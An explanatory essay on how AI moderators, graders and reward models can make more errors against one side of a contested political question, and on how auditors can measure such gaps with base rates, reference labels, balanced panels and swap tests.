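# Unequal errors by side: AI judges and moderators on contested questions

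## What does it mean for an AI judge to err against one side?

An AI judge is any AI system that judges text and whose verdicts people act on. Such systems remove posts from social networks, mark answers to questions, and score text that developers use to train other models. Many of the texts concern contested questions, such as an election, a border dispute, or the safety of a vaccine. A question is contested if sizeable groups hold opposed views on it, even if the facts settle it. The sides are the opposed groups or positions, such as parties, nations, or the believers and sceptics of a claim. A judge may reach the right verdict on most of these texts and still make mistakes that mainly disadvantage one side, which a single accuracy figure will not show.

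### Three kinds of judge

The most familiar kind is the moderation classifier, which sorts posts by whether they break a platform's rules. The classifier may be a small model built for one rule or a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is replacing human reviewers with large language models. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that these models had taken over about half of the company's review requests by June 2026, and that Meta aimed for at least 90% automation for some kinds of violation by the end of the year.

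A language model can also work as a grader, scoring another model's answers against written criteria. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used the company's model GPT-5 thinking to score answers from 0 to 1 for faults such as one-sided coverage. The answers were to about 500 questions that OpenAI wrote on 100 topics, with five questions per topic from different political standpoints. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports a similar exercise, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded six models on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposed standpoints. Because a grader's own lean can affect all the scores it gives, Anthropic repeated part of the work with other graders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed about even-handedness on 92% of samples, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. This is good evidence that the grading is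 consistent, but it doesn't rule out a lean that both graders share.

Developers train a reward model to score answers, then use the scores to train another model, which learns to produce answers that score well. Developers use rewards to shape political conduct, among other things. Anthropic rewards Claude during training for answers that come closer to a list of traits, including avoiding strong partisan stances on complex issues, though its post does not specify what kind of model computes the reward. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, as a judge in the same trials as ordinary language models, and reports that even strong judges of both kinds remain highly susceptible to several of the 12 biases it lists.

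### Two kinds of error

A false positive is an acceptable text that the judge wrongly flags, rejects or marks down. A false negative is a violating, false or poor text that the judge wrongly lets through or marks up. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that the judge flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of violating texts that it misses, so the two rates have different denominators. When a reward model compares two answers and prefers the worse one, it makes both errors at once. If the answers take opposite sides of a dispute, the mistake helps one side at the other's expense.

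"Positive" here means flagged, as a medical test is positive when it detects a disease. Papers on graders often use the word for an answer the grader accepts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats "correct" as the positive class. Its illustrative judge accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. The 30% is the false-positive rate under that paper's convention, but the false-negative rate under the one used here and in moderation. Readers comparing results from the two literatures need to check which convention each paper uses, or they will mistake a lenient grader for a harsh one.

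*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) also uses the graders' convention, and its results show that a high accuracy figure can hide a high error rate on one side. In the study, 14 language models checked feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty student programs. The checkers typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback and caught less than 25% of the invalid. In the terms used here, that is a false-positive rate under 4% and a false-negative rate above 75%. But because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a checker with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right about 91% of the time. A checker that accepted everything would be right slightly more often, at 92.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid. On the same mix, its accuracy would be about 82%, the lowest of the three.

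### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

Accuracy can hide a difference between sides in the same way. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 posts from each side of a dispute, and 500 of each side's posts break the rules. (In practice, the share of posts that break the rules, called the base rate, may differ between sides, and people may dispute which posts those are.) The judge has a 20% false-positive rate and a 10% false-negative rate on side A, and a 10% false-positive rate and a 20% false-negative rate on side B.

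| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable posts wrongly removed, of 500 | 100 | 50 |
| Violating posts wrongly let through, of 500 | 50 | 100 |
| All errors, of 1,000 | 150 | 150 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Posts removed in all | 550 | 450 |

The judge is equally accurate on both sides, but it removes twice as many acceptable posts from side A and lets through twice as many violations from side B. The side gap is the difference between the two sides in either the false-positive rate or the false-negative rate. In this example, both gaps are ten percentage points. Both disadvantage side A's speakers, because the judge removes their posts more readily whether or not the posts break the rules.

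Meta's published figures are averages that cannot show such a gap. Meta (2026) announced that in early tests its newer systems caught twice as much violating sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes a later company statement that, on average, the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Suppose human reviewers had made 300 mistakes on the 2,000 posts above, 150 on each side. A system with 13% fewer would make 261. If 200 of those were on side A and 61 on side B, the average would improve even though mistakes on side A rose by a third.

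The question came before a court during Brazil's 2026 presidential election. President Lula's campaign complained that Meta was restricting its posts and favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, whose campaign later said it had also been treated unfairly. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. Wallace reports that electoral prosecutors replied that the errors varied by candidate, which they thought undermined Meta's explanation. But that variation doesn't establish intent, because a purely technical fault can affect one side more than the other. The Lula campaign's evidence included an automatic translation that turned "Flávio, future prisoner" into "Flávio future president", which could result from a hostile design or a poor translation model. A list of wrongful restrictions also can't show by itself that Meta's systems erred more against one side. One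 would need to know how many acceptable posts each campaign published and what share of them the systems restricted.

### Side gap and overall strictness

Overall strictness is how readily a judge flags texts, regardless of side. A strict judge produces many false positives and few false negatives, and a lenient judge does the opposite. A developer can usually trade one error for the other by moving the threshold score above which the judge flags a text. A judge that wrongly removed 30% of acceptable posts from each side and missed 5% of violations from each would be strict but have no side gap. The judge in the table has a side gap even though it is neither strict nor lenient overall, since both of its error rates are 15% across the 2,000 posts.

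Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hate*, use a measure that resembles a bias test but tests strictness. They had three models sort memes into hateful and neutral, and subtracted each model's false-positive rate from its false-negative rate. A positive result means under-moderation, a negative one means over-moderation, and zero means a symmetric error profile. LLaVA, a small open model that they had trained on the memes' original labels, missed 75% of the hateful memes and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, for a score of 0.74. GPT-5.1, which they used without further training, missed 17% and wrongly flagged 22%, for a score of −0.05. This difference is useful to know, but the calculation doesn't divide the memes by side. LLaVA might miss attacks on every group equally and still score 0.74 with no side gap, while the judge in the table would score zero (15 minus 15) despite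 its side gap.

Computing the same difference separately for each side helps only in part. The judge in the table would score −0.10 on side A and +0.10 on side B, which shows that it treats the sides differently. But another judge might make both errors at a rate of 20% on side A and 5% on side B, perhaps because it handles side A's dialect badly. That judge would score zero on each side despite being four times as likely to get side A's posts wrong, so the two error rates have to be kept separate.

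A low false positive rate does not rule out a gap between sides. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) measured how much that rate changed with different topic prefixes. For GPT-3.5, it rose by about 1.2 percentage points with a Republican topic and 0.4 with a Democratic one. Both shifts are small, but they differ by party, and the paper cautions that a model with fewer false positives does not necessarily have weaker topic-level bias.

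The same treatment can also change strictness in one model and may create a side gap in another. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave language models left-wing or right-wing personas and had them look for hate speech against political groups. In the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, left-wing personas flagged more posts than right-wing ones regardless of which group was attacked, which is a difference in strictness. In two larger models, the persona's effect depended on which group was attacked, which could produce a side gap. The paper reports shares of posts flagged rather than error rates, so we can tell that the persona changed the verdicts but not which persona was more accurate.

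### The speaker's side and the target's side

That experiment sorted posts by whom they attacked, while the table above sorted them by who wrote them. Every text has a speaker, and it may also have a target, usually on a different side. The comment "Flávio, future prisoner" comes from an opponent of Flávio Bolsonaro and targets him. If the rules permit insults to politicians and a judge removes the comment anyway, the false positive harms the speaker. If the comment had been a real threat and the judge had left it up, the false negative would have harmed Bolsonaro.

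So a gap in false negatives alone does not show who is harmed. The judge in the table lets through 100 of side B's violations. If those posts attack side A, the judge harms side A both by removing its acceptable posts and by leaving up the abuse aimed at it. If they are scams that target side B's supporters, the judge's leniency towards side B's speakers harms side B's own supporters.

Sorting results by target can even lead to the opposite conclusion from sorting them by speaker. A judge that flags nearly any text mentioning a religious minority will catch most attacks on that minority, but will also remove much of what its members write about themselves. The judge appears to protect the minority when results are sorted by target, and to suppress it when they are sorted by speaker. Both descriptions are accurate, so a study that reports only one omits part of the judge's effect on the group.

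A missed attack counts as an error only if its reference label, the verdict that researchers take as correct, classes it as an attack. In the meme collection that Herrmann and colleagues used, 92% of the memes their annotators marked as racist had the original label "hateful", compared with 35% of those marked as politically intolerant, a category that covers denying opponents' legitimacy. If a judge missed the other 65% of the politically intolerant memes, none of those misses would count as false negatives under the original labels.

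### Why a political questionnaire is a poor guide

Asking a judge about its politics is no substitute for counting its errors. Many studies have given language models political questionnaires and found that their answers lean left of centre, but this does not show that the models judge right-wing texts more harshly. A questionnaire records which statements a model endorses, whereas judging means applying a standard to somebody else's text. One model could endorse most of side A's programme and still apply a rule against threats evenly, while another could give centrist answers to every question and regularly misread side B's slang as abuse. OpenAI gives a related reason for avoiding such tests, which is that multiple-choice questions cover only a narrow range of everyday use.

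A Swiss study shows that a model's questionnaire answers may carry over poorly even to a similar task. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 language models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a service that matches Swiss voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models agreed most with the left-wing parties and least with the right. Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums and had them answer yes or no. One refused almost every time. The other eight agreed most with the voting recommendations of the centre. They had been 4 percentage points closer to the Social Democrats than to the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but were 22 points closer to Die Mitte on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict the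 direction of its votes (rank correlation −0.25, p = 0.55).

Two of the models are unusually clear examples of strictness without a gap between the sides. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, answered no to 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive vote and to 94% of those where yes was the conservative one. For the French model Mistral, the figures were 78% and 88%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Barmettler interprets this as aversion to change. It may also help explain the wider result, because Swiss left-wing parties more often recommend change, so a model that rejects more proposals of every kind will agree with the left less often even if it doesn't favour the right.

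The study found no correlation, but it tested only eight models, too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Part of the fall in agreement also comes from replacing a four-point scale with yes or no, though Barmettler argues that the change of scale cannot explain the change of direction. More importantly, a vote on a bill still expresses the model's own preference. Moderating a post about that bill or grading an essay that argues against it is further removed from stating a preference, and the study measured neither.

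## When does unequal treatment count as unequal error?

Complaints about biased moderation usually begin with a count of penalties, but one side may lose more posts or accounts because it breaks the rules more often. Counting mistakes instead of penalties avoids that problem, but the sides often disagree about which verdicts were mistakes.

### Base rates

Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 posts from each side of a dispute. On both sides it wrongly flags 5% of acceptable posts and misses 20% of violations, so it has no side gap. But 10% of side A's posts break the rules, compared with 20% of side B's.

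| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 100 | 200 |
| Acceptable posts | 900 | 800 |
| Violating posts flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Acceptable posts flagged | 45 | 40 |
| All flags | 125 | 200 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 36% | 20% |

The judge flags 60% more posts from side B than from side A, which side B's members may call bias. Side A's members can answer that 36% of the flags on their posts are wrong, compared with 20% for side B. Both figures are accurate, and neither comes from a side gap. Side A has fewer violations for the judge to catch and more acceptable posts for it to flag by mistake, so a larger share of the flags on side A's posts are wrong.

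A developer could try to make the flags equally reliable on both sides. On side B, 80% of flags are right. To match that on side A while still catching 80 violations, the judge could wrongly flag only 20 of side A's 900 acceptable posts. Its false-positive rate would then be 2.2% on side A and 5% on side B, so it would be more than twice as likely to remove an acceptable post from side B as one from side A. Catching more of side A's violations would not be enough to make the flags equally reliable. If the judge caught all 100 and still made 45 wrong flags, 31% of its flags on side A would be wrong, compared with 20% on side B.

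### The impossibility result

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this conflict is general. One equation connects the base rate, the reliability of flags and the two error rates:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r × (1 − false-negative rate)

Here p is the base rate and r is the share of flags that are right. In the example, 0.1/0.9 × 0.36/0.64 × 0.8 = 0.05 for side A, and 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.05 for side B. If two sides have the same r but different values of p, at least one error rate must differ between them. The exception is a judge that never flags an acceptable post, because all its flags are right whatever the base rate.

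Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about judges that give each case a probability. They set three conditions. A score must mean the same thing on each side, so that about 30% of the posts scored at 30% are violations. Violating posts must receive the same average score on both sides, and so must acceptable posts. All three can hold only if the judge predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. The theorem also rules out the exception in Chouldechova's equation, because low scores, like high ones, must mean the same thing on each side. If the judge in the table made no false positives but missed 20% of violations, 2.2% of the posts it passed from side A would be violations, compared with 4.8% from side B. The conditions can't hold even approximately unless prediction is nearly perfect or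 the base rates are nearly equal. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this applies to human decision-makers as well as algorithms.

Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. Because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, a tool with equally reliable ratings had to have unequal error rates. Chouldechova calculated that equalising the false-positive rates while keeping the ratings equally reliable would have meant missing about 70% of the black defendants who reoffended.

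The result shows that a developer has to choose what to equalise, but it doesn't justify every gap in error rates. Chouldechova suggests that letting reliability differ may sometimes be the best choice. One way to do that is to set a different threshold for each group. On a platform, that could mean a stricter or looser threshold for a post depending on its author's party, which many users would regard as unequal treatment in itself.

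There is still a good reason to define a side gap by error rates. People who write acceptable posts can't control how often their allies break the rules, and equal false-positive rates give them all the same risk of wrongful removal. The reliability of flags matters more to whoever acts on them. A human reviewer with time to recheck 50 flags from the example would find more mistakes among side A's.

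### Suspensions on Twitter

*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examined how far differences in behaviour could explain unequal penalties on Twitter. From 100,000 users who had shared hashtags about the US election in October 2020, the researchers sampled 9,000, half of whom had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, according to the study's press release, *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024).

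The researchers then looked at which news sites the users had linked to in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of laypeople rated 60 sites for trustworthiness. By both sets of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. It still shared far more of them when the researchers used ratings from Republican laypeople alone. The researchers also estimated that the Trump group's accounts were more likely to be bots, which could be a separate reason for suspension. Mosleh and colleagues found similar links between conservatism and low-quality news in seven other datasets, which included data from 16 countries.

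This is strong evidence that a politically neutral rule against misinformation would have penalised the Trump group more. It does not show that Twitter's error rates were equal, and Mosleh accepts that the analysis doesn't rule out bias by the platform. The fourfold difference is in links to low-quality sites, while measuring error rates would require knowing which accounts deserved suspension.

The same suspension figures are compatible with very different error rates. Suppose that 5% of the Biden group deserved suspension, and that Twitter suspended 90% of those accounts and no others, so it suspended 4.5% of the group. If about 22% of the Trump group deserved suspension, the same error rates would produce that group's 19.6% suspension rate. If only 15% did, and Twitter caught 90% of them, it must also have suspended about 7% of the blameless accounts in the Trump group. If 30% did, Twitter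 could have suspended no blameless accounts and missed about 35% of the offenders, making it more lenient towards the Trump group than the Biden group.

### Why the reference labels matter

To choose between those possibilities, somebody has to decide which accounts deserved suspension. Chouldechova's data had a milder form of this problem because they recorded only which defendants the authorities caught reoffending. US police at the time cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch a larger share of offenders from one group than from another, the measured error rates will be misleading. The problem is often harder in moderation, because no later event shows whether a post was abusive.

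A modest change in the labels can create or remove a gap between the sides' error rates. In the example with equal error rates, the judge wrongly flagged 45 of side A's posts. Suppose new labellers decide that 30 of those 45 were violations after all. Side A's false-positive rate falls from 5% to 1.7% (15 of 870), and its false-negative rate falls from 20% to 15% (20 of 130). The judge's verdicts haven't changed, but the judge now appears to favour side A.

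### Established fact

For some claims, the evidence settles the label. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared how *The Washington Post* and the fact-checking site PolitiFact had assessed statements Donald Trump made as president. The two outlets agreed almost completely on whether a statement was true, and moderately on how deceptive it was.

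The material that platforms need to check can be harder to judge. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three professional fact-checkers researched 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had selected for checking. They could rate each article as true, misleading or false, or say that they couldn't tell. All three chose the same category for only 49.3% of the articles, and each chose a different one for 8.7%. Their accuracy ratings also agreed less on political articles (an average correlation of 0.56) than on others (0.69). If an auditor used only one fact-checker, the labels would depend partly on who it was.

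People can agree that a claim is false and still disagree about whether to remove it. *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* (Appel, Pan and Roberts, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans read headlines that, they were told, fact-checkers had established were false. Democrats said the platform should remove the headline 69% of the time, and Republicans 34%. A large difference remained among respondents who agreed that the headlines were inaccurate. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) also found that partisan differences over removal persisted among people with accurate beliefs about the subject. Established facts can therefore show whether a judge of truth is wrong, but they can show whether a moderator is wrong only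 if the rule requires false claims to be removed.

### The written rule

Auditors can instead ask whether a verdict follows from the platform's rules. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) did this for more than 193,000 decisions a moderation model made about Reddit content. A second language model checked whether each decision followed from the written rules, and whether the opposite decision could have too. Compared with human moderators' decisions, the moderation model seemed to miss many violations. But the second model judged about 80% of these apparent misses defensible under the rules. The human moderators had often applied unwritten norms or chosen one of two permissible verdicts.

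The finding that rules often permit either verdict is plausible, though the two researchers work for Reddit and their auditor was a language model that could itself be biased. The auditor classified 18% of decisions in a random sample as ones where the rules permitted either verdict, and 25% in a sample with more contested cases. Ambiguity fell by 10.8 percentage points when the auditor was given more specific versions of one community's rules.

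Such ambiguity lets a judge be biased without breaking the rules. Suppose the rules permit either verdict on 200 of each side's 1,000 posts. A judge that removed all 200 from side A and none from side B would have made 400 defensible decisions. Checking decisions against the rules catches only verdicts the rules forbid, so it would miss this uneven use of discretion.

People who apply detailed guidelines have the same difficulty. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. They agreed on every post in a set of safe ones, but disagreed on 163 in a set of moderated posts and on 120 in a set close to the moderated posts. A third annotator settled the disagreements, most of which concerned rudeness, intolerance or threats. Political insults are likely to fall into those categories.

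The wording of the question also affects how many violations labellers report. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of labelling images and online comments. One group was asked whether features that a rule prohibits were present, and any "yes" counted as a violation. Another group saw the rule and was asked whether the item broke it. The questions about features produced more violations in all four settings, by under 8 percentage points for clothing and online comments and by 15 to 20 points for school meals and pets. Items that labellers disagreed on were usually more likely to get significantly different labels from the two methods. So if one side's posts are more often borderline, asking about features could raise that side's apparent base rate more than the other's.

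### A politically balanced panel

A panel drawn equally from both parties is harder to accuse of partisanship than a single expert, and it can also be accurate. Allen and colleagues hired fact-checkers to rate articles and asked 1,128 laypeople to rate the same articles from the headline and opening lines alone. When the laypeople could see who had published an article, the average rating from a balanced group of eight agreed with the fact-checkers' ratings about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Groups of 22 or more agreed with the fact-checkers even better.

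An unbalanced panel of annotators can shift the labels. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which had people label posts about US elections, annotators further to the right were more likely to label a post as hate speech and slightly less likely to label it as speculation. Both correlations were weak (about 0.14 and −0.07), but weak tendencies can still matter if most of a panel shares them. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) argues more generally that merging annotators' labels into one favours whichever group is most numerous among them, rather than approximating the truth.

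In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) simulated what this could do to moderation. They used data from 16,221 Americans who had rated the toxicity of 102,463 comments and said which ones a platform should remove. In each run they drew a panel of 20 people, and for each comment, one randomly chosen panel member who had rated it decided whether to remove it. They measured how much this reduced the toxicity that a group perceived. As the share of men on the panel rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%.

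Panels that matched the general population did not protect all groups equally. On such a panel, lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) users saw a smaller reduction than other users, and they caught up only when LGB members made up about 40% of the panel, or about 70% when five members voted on each comment. Black users saw the smallest reduction of any racial group, between 10.6% and 13.5%, on all four panels that the researchers modelled on real populations. Their reduction reached nearly 30% on panels where Black members dominated.

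These results concern demographic groups and may not carry over to parties. More importantly, Chen and Lee measured only the toxicity left after moderation, so a panel that removed every comment, including the acceptable ones, would score perfectly for every group. The simulation is therefore better evidence about who is harmed by missed abuse than about false positives. But it does show that auditors have to decide what "balanced" means, because a small group will usually be outvoted on a panel that represents it proportionally.

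### Approval from both sides

Researchers can report each side's ratings separately instead of merging them across a panel. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) use these separate ratings to define a neutral answer to a question about values, where no fact could provide the label. They first discard any answer if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. They then choose the remaining answer with the smallest difference in approval between the sides.

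The researchers tested the idea on 20 divisive US issues with 7,434 participants, who stated their own positions and rated answers from five AI models. They converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. They also had GPT 5.4 write one-sided answers and balanced ones, which gave each side a short paragraph.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
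| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Each side approved of the balanced answer only slightly less than one that favored its own position, and the balanced answer best met the definition on 60% of the issues. Equal approval isn't enough. The two sides approved of Grok's default answers almost equally, but both preferred Claude's.

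This standard could supply labels for a grader of political answers. If a grader marks an answer down as slanted when both sides strongly approve of it, that is a reason to suspect the grader. However, Stray and colleagues tested answers rather than graders, and both sides could approve of an answer that is false. They chose questions of policy over questions of fact. They expect each side's objections to misleading arguments to make answers more accurate, but they haven't tested this. A later section covers whether reward models confuse truth with political lean.

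The standard also assumes that both sides deserve a hearing. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the answer changed from their own side's case to a balanced one. One participant complained that school vouchers have no second side to consider. To decide who counts as a side, Stray and colleagues suggest that if an answer has room for k positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population should have one. Because this rule depends only on how many people hold a view, it would include a popular falsehood and exclude a small minority that is right. They also discuss the objection that treating a powerful side and a weak one equally preserves the imbalance. They reply that equal approval gives a minority more weight than its numbers would, and that the sides often dispute which of them is the powerful one.

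### Consistency under a swap

A swap test changes only the side in a text and checks whether the verdict changes. If a judge removes an insult to one party's voters but allows the same insult to the other party's voters, auditors can call that inconsistent without agreeing on whether the rules forbid the insult. The test can therefore reveal uneven use of discretion that a check against the written rule would miss.

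Consistency between two verdicts doesn't show that either is correct, as the experiment by Appel and colleagues illustrates. It wasn't a true swap test, because the headlines favouring each party were different, but each respondent judged one of each kind. Republicans wanted to remove about 34% of false headlines, whichever party they favoured. Democrats wanted to remove 75% of those that favoured Republicans and 64% of those that favoured Democrats. Republicans were more consistent. But if the platform's rule were to remove every false headline, Democrats would have made fewer errors on both sides, missing 25% of the headlines that favoured Republicans and 36% of those that favoured Democrats, while Republicans would have missed about 66% of each.

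Democrats, like Republicans, were more inclined to think a headline accurate if it favoured their party, even after reading that it was false. Appel and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about 62% of the gap between Democrats' wish to remove pro-Republican headlines and their wish to remove pro-Democratic ones. A swap test would show this gap but not its cause.

### Whether every standard takes a side

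Each of these standards arguably favours somebody. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of Republicans considered fact-checkers biased, so labels from fact-checkers will not persuade many of them. A platform's owners write its rules, and whoever assembles a panel decides which groups to balance. Even a swap test depends on two statements being equivalent once the names have changed, which one side may deny.

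The objection is right that no standard is free of such choices, but different standards may lean in different directions. If fact-checkers lean left, their labels may exaggerate a difference that counts against conservatives. Ratings by Republican laypeople should lean the other way, if they lean at all. The Republican-only panel in the Twitter study is useful evidence because the difference in low-quality links remained under the standard least likely to produce it.

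Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, reached a similar result with another standard. They used Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users propose corrections to posts. The system rates a note as helpful only if users who usually disagree with each other approve of it. Republicans had written 60% of the posts with proposed notes and 70% of those with notes rated helpful, 2.3 times as many as Democrats. If Democratic users had been targeting Republicans, this requirement for agreement should have lowered the Republican share. Republicans weren't posting more, either, since Democrats had written most of the posts in a random sample. But that comparison doesn't account for how many people saw each post, and widely seen posts probably attract more notes.

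Agreement between standards is weaker evidence if they share a fault. According to Allen and colleagues, people's trust in news publishers depends largely on familiarity. Republican and Democratic laypeople may both distrust a small conservative site they have never heard of, even if its reporting is sound, so both panels in the Twitter study could have underrated such sites. Community Notes avoids this fault because users assess individual posts. It has different weaknesses, so errors in the ratings are unlikely to explain both results.

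Both studies concern how the sides behave, but auditors can use the same approach to test a judge's errors by recalculating each side's false-positive and false-negative rates under several sets of reference labels. If a judge wrongly flags more of side A's posts under labels from fact-checkers, a balanced panel and a panel of side B's supporters, anyone who blames the labels would need to explain why side B's supporters made the same mistake as the others. If the gap changes direction between sets of labels, the auditors should report both results, because the disagreement is about what the rules should forbid.

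## How can a test compare the two sides fairly?

After settling on reference labels, auditors have to choose the texts. If side A's test posts are harder to judge than side B's, even a judge with no lean will make more mistakes on side A. Four designs deal with this problem in different ways. A swap test changes only the group, party or politician that a text names. A mirrored-argument test gives the judge a case for each side, written to be equally strong. A labelled natural sample uses real posts that auditors sort by side and reference label. An attribution test changes only a text's stated author.

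Suppose a platform bans users from comparing a party's voters to animals, but lets them report or criticise someone else's comparison. Auditors want to know whether the platform's AI judge applies the rule equally to Republicans and Democrats.

| Design | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Whether a name alone changes the verdict | Errors caused by the way each side really writes |
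| Mirrored arguments | Whether the judge is harsher on one side's typical case | Whether the cases were really equal |
| Labelled natural sample | Each side's error rates on real posts | Why the rates differ |
| Attribution | Whether the author's identity alone changes the verdict | Bias against what a side says |

### Swap tests

The auditors could submit "Republican voters are rats" and "Democratic voters are rats". Both posts break the rule, so if the judge removes only one of them, the party's name must have made the difference.

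Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) put this test in mathematical form in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. If f(x) is the judge's score for text x, and x′ is the same text with another group's name, the judge passes when |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every pair, where ε is the largest difference the auditors will tolerate. One classifier they examined rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%.

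They also averaged |f(x) − f(x′)| over a whole set of texts. That average measures how much names affect the score, but not in which direction. A judge that is harsher on Republicans in every pair could get the same average as one that is harsher on Republicans in half the pairs and on Democrats in the rest. To find a side gap, auditors need to keep the sign. They should also record verdicts, since a change in score affects a post only if it moves the score across the threshold.

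Language models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so a swap test needs a baseline. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, gave seven language models 5,600 pairs of prompts about invented violations of international law. One version might have Russia attacking Ukraine, and the other Ukraine attacking Russia. Claude Opus 4.5 scored how differently the model had treated the two countries, on a scale from 0 to 15. For comparison, the researchers used pairs of fictional countries and pairs of countries with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany. They also measured the effect of rewording a prompt's opening sentence without changing the countries.

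Rewording alone changed the answers substantially. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points for countries in conflict or political tension, and 0.57 for the comparison pairs. Without these baselines, the researchers would have mistaken much ordinary inconsistency for bias. The scores measure how models write about countries, not a moderator's errors, but the same controls would suit the invented rule. Auditors could reword the insult as "Voters for the Republicans are rats" and add an insult to the voters of a fictional party.

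To check the grader, Abboud and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders, repeated the scoring with a second model, and hid the countries' names in some of the pairs. Hiding the names barely changed Claude's scores. Other audits may be less robust. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which used several language models to compare the neutrality of two encyclopedias, found that the choice of grader materially affected the result and recommended a diverse panel of graders. An audit that only records whether a moderator flags each post doesn't need a grader.

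### When a changed verdict is correct

Swapping the party named in a post can also change the post's meaning. The donkey is the Democratic Party's symbol, so "The Democratic donkeys lost again" is a routine joke about an election, while "The Republican donkeys lost again" is an insult. A judge that removed only the second post would be applying a rule against insults sensibly. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", where only the first is a common insult.

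One version may also be true and the other false. "At yesterday's rally the senator called Republican voters rats" is a permitted report if the senator said it. If the senator said no such thing about Democrats, the swapped version is an invented quotation, and the exception for reports doesn't cover it.

Abboud and colleagues tried to avoid this by setting every scenario in the future, where it could not match or contradict a real event. Some models still rejected a scenario as factually wrong for only one of the two countries. Qwen3.5-122B, a Chinese model, did so in 22.3% of the pairs involving conflict or tension. When the researchers left out pairs with a rejected premise, its score on the remaining conflict or tension pairs fell from 4.96 to 3.27. The model may have been protecting one country, or it may have found an attack more plausible in one direction than in the other. The researchers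 acknowledge that even their fictional countries can't fully separate these explanations.

History can make the same words more harmful to one group. A post comparing Black voters to apes and a post comparing white voters to apes both break the invented rule, but only the first repeats an old racist slur. A platform might reasonably suspend its author and only delete the other post. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that assuming a Muslim is a terrorist is more harmful than assuming an atheist is one. They point out that moderators often have to decide how far to escalate a case, so relative harm matters even when both posts should be removed. Relative harm is a value judgement that people on one side of a dispute may reject.

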